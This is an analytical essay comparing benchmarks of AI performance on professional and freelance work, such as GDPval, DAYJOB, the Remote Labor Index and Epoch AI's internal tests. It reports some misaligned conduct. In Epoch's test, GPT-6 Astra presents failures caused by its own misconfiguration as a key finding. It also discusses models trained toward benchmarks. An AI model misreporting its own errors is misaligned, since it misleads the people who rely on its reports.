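| Tasks | 924 of 18,797 (5%) |
| Working hours | about 10% |

Mercor summarises the last row as showing that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The covered share of hours is about twice the covered share of tasks, so the covered tasks must take up more working time than average. Mercor found that tasks are more likely to be covered in occupations with a large total wage bill. For example, lawyers' tasks have plenty of coverage, but those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any, although AI could help with much of their work too.

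Part of the 90% is work that benchmarks for software agents could never include, such as felling trees or giving massages. Wang and colleagues count only about 5,800 tasks that involve using a computer, less than a third of the database. Those tasks are a fairer target, and Mercor's 924 tasks would be roughly 16% of them. The percentage is approximate because the two studies classified tasks differently.

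Mercor acknowledges that its results are provisional and that any incomplete list of benchmarks will make coverage look lower than it is. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software engineering. It left out saturated benchmarks, so a task that AI has already mastered may look untested. The figure for working hours also depends on Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time estimates, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to it.

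Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training data that professionals produce for AI developers, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A finding that most work lacks tests helps a company that can supply them, and the limitations mostly bias the estimate in Mercor's favor. Still, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also found large gaps using a different set of benchmarks. The evidence supports the conclusion that coverage is low and lopsided, but the exact figure of 90% is less certain.

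### Tasks missing from the list

These coverage figures depend on O*NET describing jobs correctly. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) checked its descriptions of six occupations by interviewing workers about what they do. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks* (2026), 132 workers gave 2,726 reports of their daily duties, which the researchers condensed into 202 task statements. Analysts at the centre that runs O*NET accepted the statements, and another 318 workers rated how relevant and important they were.

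Of the 202 tasks in TaskNet, 79 had no equivalent in O*NET. The interviews also turned up only 75% of the 118 tasks that O*NET already listed for these occupations. The researchers then compared both lists with reports from workers whose interviews hadn't contributed to TaskNet. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers mentioned, and O*NET covered 79%. The difference was smaller for activities in job advertisements, where TaskNet covered 72.5% and O*NET covered 70.2%, so many of the 79 new tasks are probably narrow or uncommon.

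Even uncommon tasks can change exposure estimates a great deal when every task counts equally. The six occupations have about 20 official tasks each, and TaskNet adds about 13 to each. Suppose AI could help with 10 of the 20 official tasks, for an exposure of 50%. Exposure would fall to 30% if AI could help with none of the new tasks and rise to 70% if it could help with all of them. The study found that exposure estimates moved in both directions. Weighting tasks by time would reduce these changes if the new tasks take up little of the day.

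AI is also changing which tasks belong on the list. EconoTimes reports that Mercor attributes five new or altered tasks to AI, such as designing prompts in software engineering and reviewing AI-generated material in law. A fixed task list will miss such work until somebody updates it. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that better lists improve estimates of exposure but don't predict how many jobs will be lost.

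### The dispute over which work should count

Even with a perfect list of tasks, benchmark designers would have to choose which work to represent. One approach is to use the national accounts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) takes its 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the AI and chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O*NET occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors that can profit most from the strongest models. Their benchmark, also called GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, which in effect gives them a weight of zero.

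The best model on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. These scores don't measure the share of work AI can do in these fields, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that would be hard for the leading models. They discuss the difficulty of writing tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time. In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero, so the test, like a saturated one, can't show which model is better at law. Some models also lost points in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because their safety filters intervened, so a low score there can reflect a company's policy as well as a lack of ability.

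Kan and colleagues have a good case if the aim is to compare the strongest models, because easy tasks from large industries would barely distinguish them. Their case is weaker as an account of economic value because it relies on a forecast of where revenue will come from, whereas GDP and employment weights rely on existing statistics. If AI instead earns most of its revenue from modest help with ordinary office work, GDPx will have tested the wrong tasks. Even if the forecast is right, an employer in insurance learns little from GDPx.

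Weights based on GDP leave out unpaid work. The US Government Accountability Office's *Unpaid Household Work* (2026) estimates that cooking, cleaning, caring for relatives and similar work was worth at least $5.6 trillion in 2024, or about 19% of GDP. OpenAI's *LifeVal* (November 2026) tests models on some tasks people do outside their jobs, such as finding childcare, managing money and filling in government forms.

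Park (2026) explains in a Korean analysis, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, that OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time to build the LifeVal benchmark. It then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each task. The resulting 169 tasks include applying for food assistance in Texas and booking concert tickets in Michigan. The average score rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra nine months later, although the last two models in the series were only 0.6 points apart.

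Park warns against reading 80.6% as the share of tasks completed, because a task's score is an average over several attempts and may include partial credit. Part of the rise may come from optimizing for the test, since OpenAI used LifeVal to decide what to improve. Without the full set of tasks, outsiders can't repeat the test or run other companies' models on it.

The headline score counts every task equally, so booking tickets matters as much as applying for food assistance, which is odd for a test of what people value. The Chinese article *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准* (2026), which gives the number of tasks as 148 rather than 169, reports that OpenAI also asked people what they would pay for help, and estimated that American consumers would spend $1.7 trillion a year on a perfect assistant for these tasks. Weighting tasks by what people would pay might not be an improvement, because someone who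 needs food assistance can't pay much for help applying for it.

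## Benchmarks of tasks written by professionals

For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals wrote tasks based on their own past work. Several later benchmarks kept this approach and added difficulties that GDPval leaves out, such as vague requests and files that contradict each other.

### Building GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) down to information (5.4%), which includes journalism and film. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60% digital. They found only four in retail, so the total is 44 instead of 45.

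To apply the 60% threshold, GDPval used GPT-4o to label each O*NET task as either manual or "digital/knowledge work", and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. The second label means little more than "not manual". For clerks at rental counters, it includes answering the telephone and advising customers on how to care for merchandise, which helped the occupation qualify with 64%. Registered nurses scored 81%. GDPval tests only the part of this "digital/knowledge work" that produces a file.

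GDPval selects occupations by their total wages but gives each one equal weight in the score. Every occupation has 30 tasks, five of them public. Software developers in the US earn about $239 billion a year in total and concierges $1.8 billion, so weighting by wages would give developers 133 times as much influence on the score as concierges.

The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, which about one applicant in ten did. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. An industrial engineer describes manufacturing tasks that provide detailed drawings with exact measurements and ask for a redesign. The new design must account for practical matters such as visibility and walking distance.

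Every task went through at least three reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third reviewer then worked with the writer until the task was ready. The 1,320 resulting tasks take a professional about 7 hours on average. The median is 4 hours, but a few very long tasks, including one of 605 hours, raise the average.

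For the 220 public tasks, people from the same occupation blindly compared each model's deliverable with the professional's. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of experts' time. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models' deliverables often contained em dashes and Grok's occasionally included its name.

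### From 47.6% to 70.9%

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best win-or-tie rate in the 2025 study, 47.6%. It was strongest on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Some early failures were easy to fix. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs initially contained stray black squares. Telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

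In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, the benchmark Patwardhan and colleagues built. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

However, Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside company that tests AI models, has rated GPT-6 Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval. It uses the Elo scale, as in chess, and Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too early.

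A win-or-tie rate measures how often a model's work matches or beats a professional's, but doesn't show how much of it a firm could use. New graders who reviewed GPT-5's losses most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they thought the model's version was better. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and on these figures fewer than a fifth of its deliverables were unfit for use. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, for example because the work contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, but the win-or-tie rate counts them the same as any other loss.

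### Removing context from the prompt

Graders rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified. To see how much this helped, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

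The original prompts therefore contain part of the work. Someone had already decided which figures mattered and what the finished product should look like, and a firm that wanted GDPval-like results would have to pay an employee to do the same. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to AI, because professionals might also do worse with a short prompt, although at work they could ask a colleague. The experiment also used only one model and an earlier version of the task set, so its scores aren't comparable with the main results.

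### Trying the model first

OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. That figure counts only the model's own running time and fees. The research paper also considers a professional who tries the model, reviews the output and, if it isn't good enough, does the task without AI. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time for review, H is the time the professional would need alone and w is the share of outputs that beat the professional's.

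If a task takes 7 hours without the model, review takes 1.5 hours and w is 0.5, the expected time with the model is about 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 hours, a saving of 2 hours. This leaves out the model's own working time, which is only minutes. Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than R/H, the review time divided by the time the task takes without the model, which is 21% in this example. Even if the model always won, the 1.5 hours of review would limit the work to at most 4.7 times its original speed.

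On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. These are the resulting speeds, where 1 is the speed of a professional working alone:

| Model | w | Model alone | One try, then fix | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it reduced the total working time by only about 11% after including review and repairs. Using GPT-4o made the work slower.

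These estimates are too pessimistic in that they count every output that doesn't beat the professional's as worthless. An equally good output is usable, and a weaker one may need only small corrections.

In other respects they are too optimistic. They assume that the reviewer always recognises a bad output, which the BCG consultants often failed to do, and they leave out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. The calculation also uses averages, which understates the time spent redoing work because models win less often on longer tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours and the model wins 70% of them, while the other half take 12 hours and it wins 30%. The averages are still 7 hours and 50%, but the expected time spent redoing work rises from 3.5 hours to 4.5, and the total from 5 hours to 6.

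The last column of the table has a similar weakness. It is calculated as if the professional keeps trying until the model succeeds, which takes 1/w attempts on average. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% on the rest, the average number of attempts is 3.3, not the 2.5 calculated from its overall rate of 40%. A professional gains less from asking the model again when its success rate varies more between tasks.

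### Brief requests and messy files

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from Mercor, gives agents more to search through than GDPval does. Its tasks come from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting and would take a professional several hours. The agent works across several applications with tools from Google's office suite, so it has to find the relevant material before using it. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. The margins of error are almost 5 points, so their order may be due to chance. With scores this high, finding the material no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the best models.

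Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, made the request vaguer and the files less reliable as well. Their benchmark comes from the data company Surge AI and has 130 tasks, 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. The average request is much shorter than in GDPval, but the agent gets far more files, some of them irrelevant, out of date or in conflict with others:

| Average per task | GDPval, public tasks | DAYJOB, healthcare | DAYJOB, finance |
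|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 337 | 49 | 81 |
| Input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Hours for a professional | 6.7 | 13.6 | 16.6 |

In one finance task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund. The task is to review 13 files and write a short memo on anything that should stop the reports from going out. The files include the firm's pricing rules, price lists from several sources, the draft reports and two emails. One email has screenshots of share prices and a typed table of the same prices. A screenshot shows Nerovexa's share price in South African cents, but the table gives the currency as rand, which is worth 100 times as much. As a result, a holding worth about $260,000 appears in the reports as $26 million.

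A good memo identifies this error, puts the overstatement at about $25.7 million and recommends holding the reports until someone corrects the price. It must also avoid false alarms, such as treating another company's stock split as a reason for delay. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended holding the reports, but only because of two much smaller pricing problems, and it wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them. Anyone who checked only the recommendation would have accepted this memo, and the firm would then have fixed the small problems and sent the client a report that still contained the large one.

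An AI judge marks each deliverable against a rubric (20 criteria for the fund memo), and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rates, 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median pass rate among the 30 model configurations was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

The strict pass rule explains part of the difference from GDPval. Most DAYJOB rubrics have about 50 criteria, and a model that met each one 97% of the time would pass only 22% of attempts if its errors were independent (0.97⁵⁰). If meeting 90% of the criteria is enough to pass, Opus 5.5's pass rate is 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But all criteria count equally, so under a looser rule a memo could pass without its most important point. GDPval's graders compare the model's work with a person's, whereas DAYJOB's results don't show how often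 a competent professional would meet every criterion.

DAYJOB is also unrealistic in that it instructs the agent to infer what it needs from the files and not to ask for clarification. Someone who got a one-line request from a colleague would often ask a question before spending 13 hours on it.

In October 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) added 50 tax assignments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, even though this version requires answers to meet only 95% of the criteria. In one assignment, a client called Anna asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a large tax break, but she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. Anna doesn't ask about deadlines. Opus mentioned this one in all five of its attempts, and Astra never mentioned it.

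### Professional software and dependent stages

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents can use the software that professionals use. More than 250 experts helped develop it, many by submitting projects they had already completed. It has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, although 323 were still awaiting final checks at publication. The agent works on a virtual computer, where it can click through programs as well as write code. Applying a colour filter would be too small a task to qualify. One task that does qualify is to put a running cheetah into a video of another race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out of the footage and matching the colours.

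A program scores the result against a reference version or measurable criteria, without human judges. This makes testing cheaper but rules out tasks with no objective target. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Studios mostly pay designers for new games, so this requirement excludes some of the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

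At launch, the best agent scored below 50% on the easiest tier of tasks and below 10% on the hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an overall score of 59.3% for that model in September 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher in November, which implies about 64.5%. It was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, so these averages may include partial credit and may not equal the share of tasks completed.

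In all the tests above, the agent starts each task afresh, but in *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), later subtasks use files that the agent made earlier, with any errors still in them. The researchers worked with 13 experts to turn 11 real projects, including an audit, a refinancing and an interior design, into 150 subtasks. New material and client feedback arrive as the agent works. In the refinancing, the agent's findings about the company affect the loan terms, which go into a financial model that supports the talks with lenders. If the client corrects a payment amount, the agent has to change it in the schedule used for the calculations, not just record the correction in a note.

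The best of the seven systems tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 out of 100 on final deliveries and reached a 90-point threshold on half of the subtasks. Every system averaged 11 to 19 points lower on final deliveries than on subtasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to do single tasks doesn't ensure that it can complete a whole project. Some of the failures support this, such as a project in which the closing memo and the task list were inconsistent about what was holding up the work.

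However, the marks for final deliveries also cover whether the files agree with each other and whether a client could accept the whole package, so part of the gap may come from tougher marking rather than accumulated errors. The comparison between systems is also rough because there are only 11 projects, and Opus 5's 1.3-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means little. Opus 5.5, which has since succeeded Opus 5, did far better on DAYJOB.

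### Training towards the tests

A laboratory can raise a model's score on a work benchmark by training for it. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the next models as "a new standard for professional work".

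Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable results, and they hope benchmarks will have this effect in finance, law and manufacturing. If a laboratory teaches a model to reconcile accounts because a benchmark includes that task, the model has still learned something useful.

This is true only if the improvement carries over to work outside the test. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.7 points on Agents' Last Exam, and by 41.4% to 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. But it did worse on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. An employer who saw only the first two results would have expected the new model to be better at office work in general.

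Some companies that publish benchmarks also sell training data, which makes scores on their benchmarks harder to interpret. Mercor sells training data to AI developers, and Surge AI's website lists "Training" and "Off-the-Shelf" products next to its benchmarks. A laboratory can therefore buy practice tasks from the company that will later test its model. Even if none of these tasks appear in the test, the same experts may have written both and favored the same kinds of answers. The model could then learn to satisfy those particular experts, and outsiders can't tell how much this raises its score. The supplier benefits whatever the result, since low scores suggest that laboratories need more data and rising scores suggest that the data works.

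Benchmark designers take precautions to help stop models from memorising answers. Sun and colleagues have published only 150 of their tasks and plan to replace them over time. Finley and colleagues put a marker string in their public tasks so that developers can filter them out of training data. These measures don't stop a model from being trained on very similar tasks.

One way to detect overtraining is to write new questions for an old test. Mercor did this for BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. The five models at the top of its list scored between 83% and 89% on the original and between 47% and 73% on the extended version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell by 14 points, GPT-6 Sol by 26 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 38. These results show that models with nearly equal scores on a public test can score very differently on new questions. They don't prove that anyone trained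 on the old questions, because the new ones may be harder, which would lower every score and could also widen the gaps between models.

Similar results on tests from different companies are stronger evidence of real ability, because one supplier's habits can't easily explain them. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in both parts of the original DAYJOB, and on Mercor's leaderboards it came second on APEX-Agents and first in accounting and software engineering. But a laboratory can buy practice tasks from several suppliers, so the safest test for an employer is work that no supplier has seen.

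## Tests on real projects and on an employer's own tasks

Jobs that people have already finished can be used to test models on work they have not seen. These jobs have a price and a professional's result to compare with the model's. Researchers have built tests from freelance projects, and Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff.

### Software jobs scored by their pay

An early example is OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature. In some jobs the model writes code, and an automated test checks it by operating the application as a user would. In others the model acts as a manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals, and its choice counts as correct if it matches the real manager's.

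The test credits a model with the fee for every job it gets right. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $208,000 of a possible $501,000 on the public part of the test. Scoring by pay makes the result easy to understand, but it gives one $32,000 feature as much weight as 640 bug fixes at $50 each.

SWE-Lancer also covers only software, where models have since improved a lot. The best model on the leaderboards of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, solved 99.4% of a later software test, SWE-Bench Pro V2. To test models on other remote work, researchers had to use projects that a program can't check.

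### Collecting 240 finished projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists almost entirely of projects that began with a paying client. The researchers recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of checks. Most came from these freelancers, but the researchers also got permission to use some work they found online and commissioned a few pieces.

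Each project has a written brief, any files needed and the professional's deliverable. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5. Altogether the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work and $143,991 in fees, or a little over $20 an hour.

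The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues wanted evaluators to open every deliverable in a web browser and judge it immediately, so they excluded back-end programming, which has nothing to look at, and search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results. They also excluded work that depends on a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and most legal work, for privacy reasons. People can judge most of the remaining work, such as video, product design, architecture, games and music, by eye or ear.

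Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but the index therefore underestimates the share of all freelance work that AI can do. If content writing made up 10% of the market and AI could do 80% of it, an agent that managed 2.5% of everything else could do about 10% of the whole market.

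### How evaluators decide

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded. It succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but switched to one overall judgement after finding that a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators also had to apply the same tolerance to the AI's deliverable and the professional's, so they could not penalise the AI for a minor omission the professional had also made.

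Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which work the professional did. Their training also covers typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. This helps them find real defects but might make them harsher on the AI.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every success, which is a better safeguard. To look for successes that evaluators had missed, they rechecked 50 random comparisons and found none. With 95% confidence, that shows only that the rate of such mistakes is below 5.8%. A rate just under that would mean about 14 missed successes in 240 projects, more than twice the best agent's recorded total in 2025.

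As AI improves, evaluators may start to make the opposite mistake and be too generous. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, and many errors were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Later errors can be harder to see. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, so an evaluator who looked only at the picture would have overrated the work.

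### From 6 projects to 51

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 6 of the 240 projects. These are the highest automation rates since then:

| Results from | Best agent | Projects | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |

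Fable 5's success rate has been reported as 16.1% and, more recently, as 15.8%, which is the better figure to use. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the original 16.1% covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers could evaluate the rest. That corresponds to 35 successes. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale, now gives 15.8%, which would correspond to 38 successes in all 240 projects.

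On the Scale Labs leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra is one project behind Opus 5.5 with 20.8%, and Fable 5.1 has 17.9%. If the 240 projects are treated as a sample of similar freelance work, a score of 21% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the order of these three models is uncertain. But the rise from 6 projects to 51 is far too large to be due to chance.

The share of projects completed isn't the same as the share of their value. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total fees, because they were cheaper projects than average. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call autoflation, the drop in the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses AI wherever it succeeds and is cheaper:

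autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

H is the professional's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest AI that completed it. If no AI completed it, A is infinite and the buyer pays the professional. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $5. The bill falls from $1,000 to $905, so autoflation is 9.5%.

The formula assumes that the buyer already knows which projects the AI will complete, but in practice someone has to check the failures too. At 11.4 minutes per project, one person would need about 46 hours to check Manus's work on all 240 projects, and would find $1,720 worth of usable work. A real client would also have no professional's version to compare it with. Checking becomes more useful as the success rate rises, because the same hours of checking yield more usable work.

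### Better models and better set-ups

The agents tested in 2026 had much more time and better tools than those tested in 2025. In the original tests, the computer-use scaffold stopped after an hour by default, and agents could spend up to $30 on a project but spent an average of $2.34. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed agents 24 hours on a virtual computer with over 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose fees are higher. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

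A critic's review might catch some of the faults found in the 2025 tests, where 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. It wouldn't necessarily fix the most common problem, poor quality, which affected 45.6% of deliverables, because an agent may lack the skill, such as drawing, to act on the criticism.

Results from the intervening months suggest that more time and software did little by themselves. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more pre-installed software when it took the test. It completed nine projects, only three more than Manus, even though it was also a newer model.

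The mid-2026 results provide a cleaner comparison because Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same scaffold, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Most of this difference must come from the model, although Fable 5's larger budget may have allowed somewhat more work as well as covering its higher prices. The earlier rise, from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8, involved both a new model and a new set-up. About two-thirds of the total rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore occurred without a change of scaffold.

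The remaining third could be due to either cause. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improves results but doesn't say by how much. Running Opus 4.6 again in the new set-up would settle the question, since any improvement would have to come from the scaffold, the time or the money.

Giving an agent a more generous set-up is fair, because a client cares about the finished product, not the number of attempts. But the set-up affects costs. The median project in the index cost $200, so an agent that used its full $150 budget would save the client only $50 on that project, minus the cost of checking the work.

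### Three benchmarks, three very different scores

In February 2026 the top scores on three benchmarks of office and freelance work were 74%, 30% and 4%. Brand and Burnham compared how the tests differ:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals | Finished freelance projects |
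| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Office files | Text answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Grading | People compare with a professional's work | An AI judge applies a rubric | People compare with a professional's work |

Task length can't explain the whole pattern of scores, though Brand and Burnham give it as one of two reasons for the low score on the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and still had a much lower top score than GDPval. In later results from the index, the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a person, and success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed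 at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Brand and Burnham's other reason, the type of output, fits the evidence better. Models were generally weaker with images and sound than with text, and the early scaffolds made this worse. One scaffold steered every model towards the same video generator, Veo 3, so a model's video could be no better than what Veo produced. Veo often got written words wrong, which would spoil an advertisement however well the model had planned it.

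Scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents probably differ partly because of the amount of information supplied. In APEX-Agents, the right files are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. Reviewers also used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, whereas GDPval had only a basic difficulty filter, so some of the gap reflects how hard the designers wanted their tests to be.

Results since February also suggest that searching through cluttered folders is easier for AI than producing video and 3D models that a client would pay for. The best score on APEX-Agents, which involves the first kind of work, has risen to about 75%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which involves the second, has reached only 21%.

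None of the three scores measures the share of jobs, or even of remote work, that AI could take over. GDPval would be more useful to an employer who wants reports and spreadsheets, and the Remote Labor Index to one who commissions animations. Either employer would also need to know whether their own files are as tidy as those in the test.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid some of this guesswork by testing models on its own tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this in early 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as AI improves. The models failed all of Ho's tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

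In its Automation Reports, Epoch then extended the idea to other staff. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to employees.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric criteria. Hong and colleagues judged that the work on every task would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short. Hong and colleagues also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled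 to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

A missing criterion can matter a great deal. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the code, charts and writing were all good.

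In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a crowded chart, while the designer's version was clean and simple. In general, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

Work that needs revision can still save time, but if its errors are as well hidden as Astra's, fixing it might take longer than starting from scratch. The rubric score doesn't show which is the case, so an employer would also have to time the revisions.

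The finding that AI failed every task also depends on how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The 65% figure therefore excludes the clearest success in the exercise. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always look difficult, much as the Remote Labor Index looks harder without content writing. Counting retired tasks separately would show how much of the work has moved to AI.

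### What real projects gain and lose

Finished projects are useful mainly because test designers didn't invent the work. People wanted an advertisement for a tree-care company or an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and the professional's version shows what counts as good enough. Scale AI says it chose freelance work because such work gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. Each project is self-contained and has a clear brief and a price.

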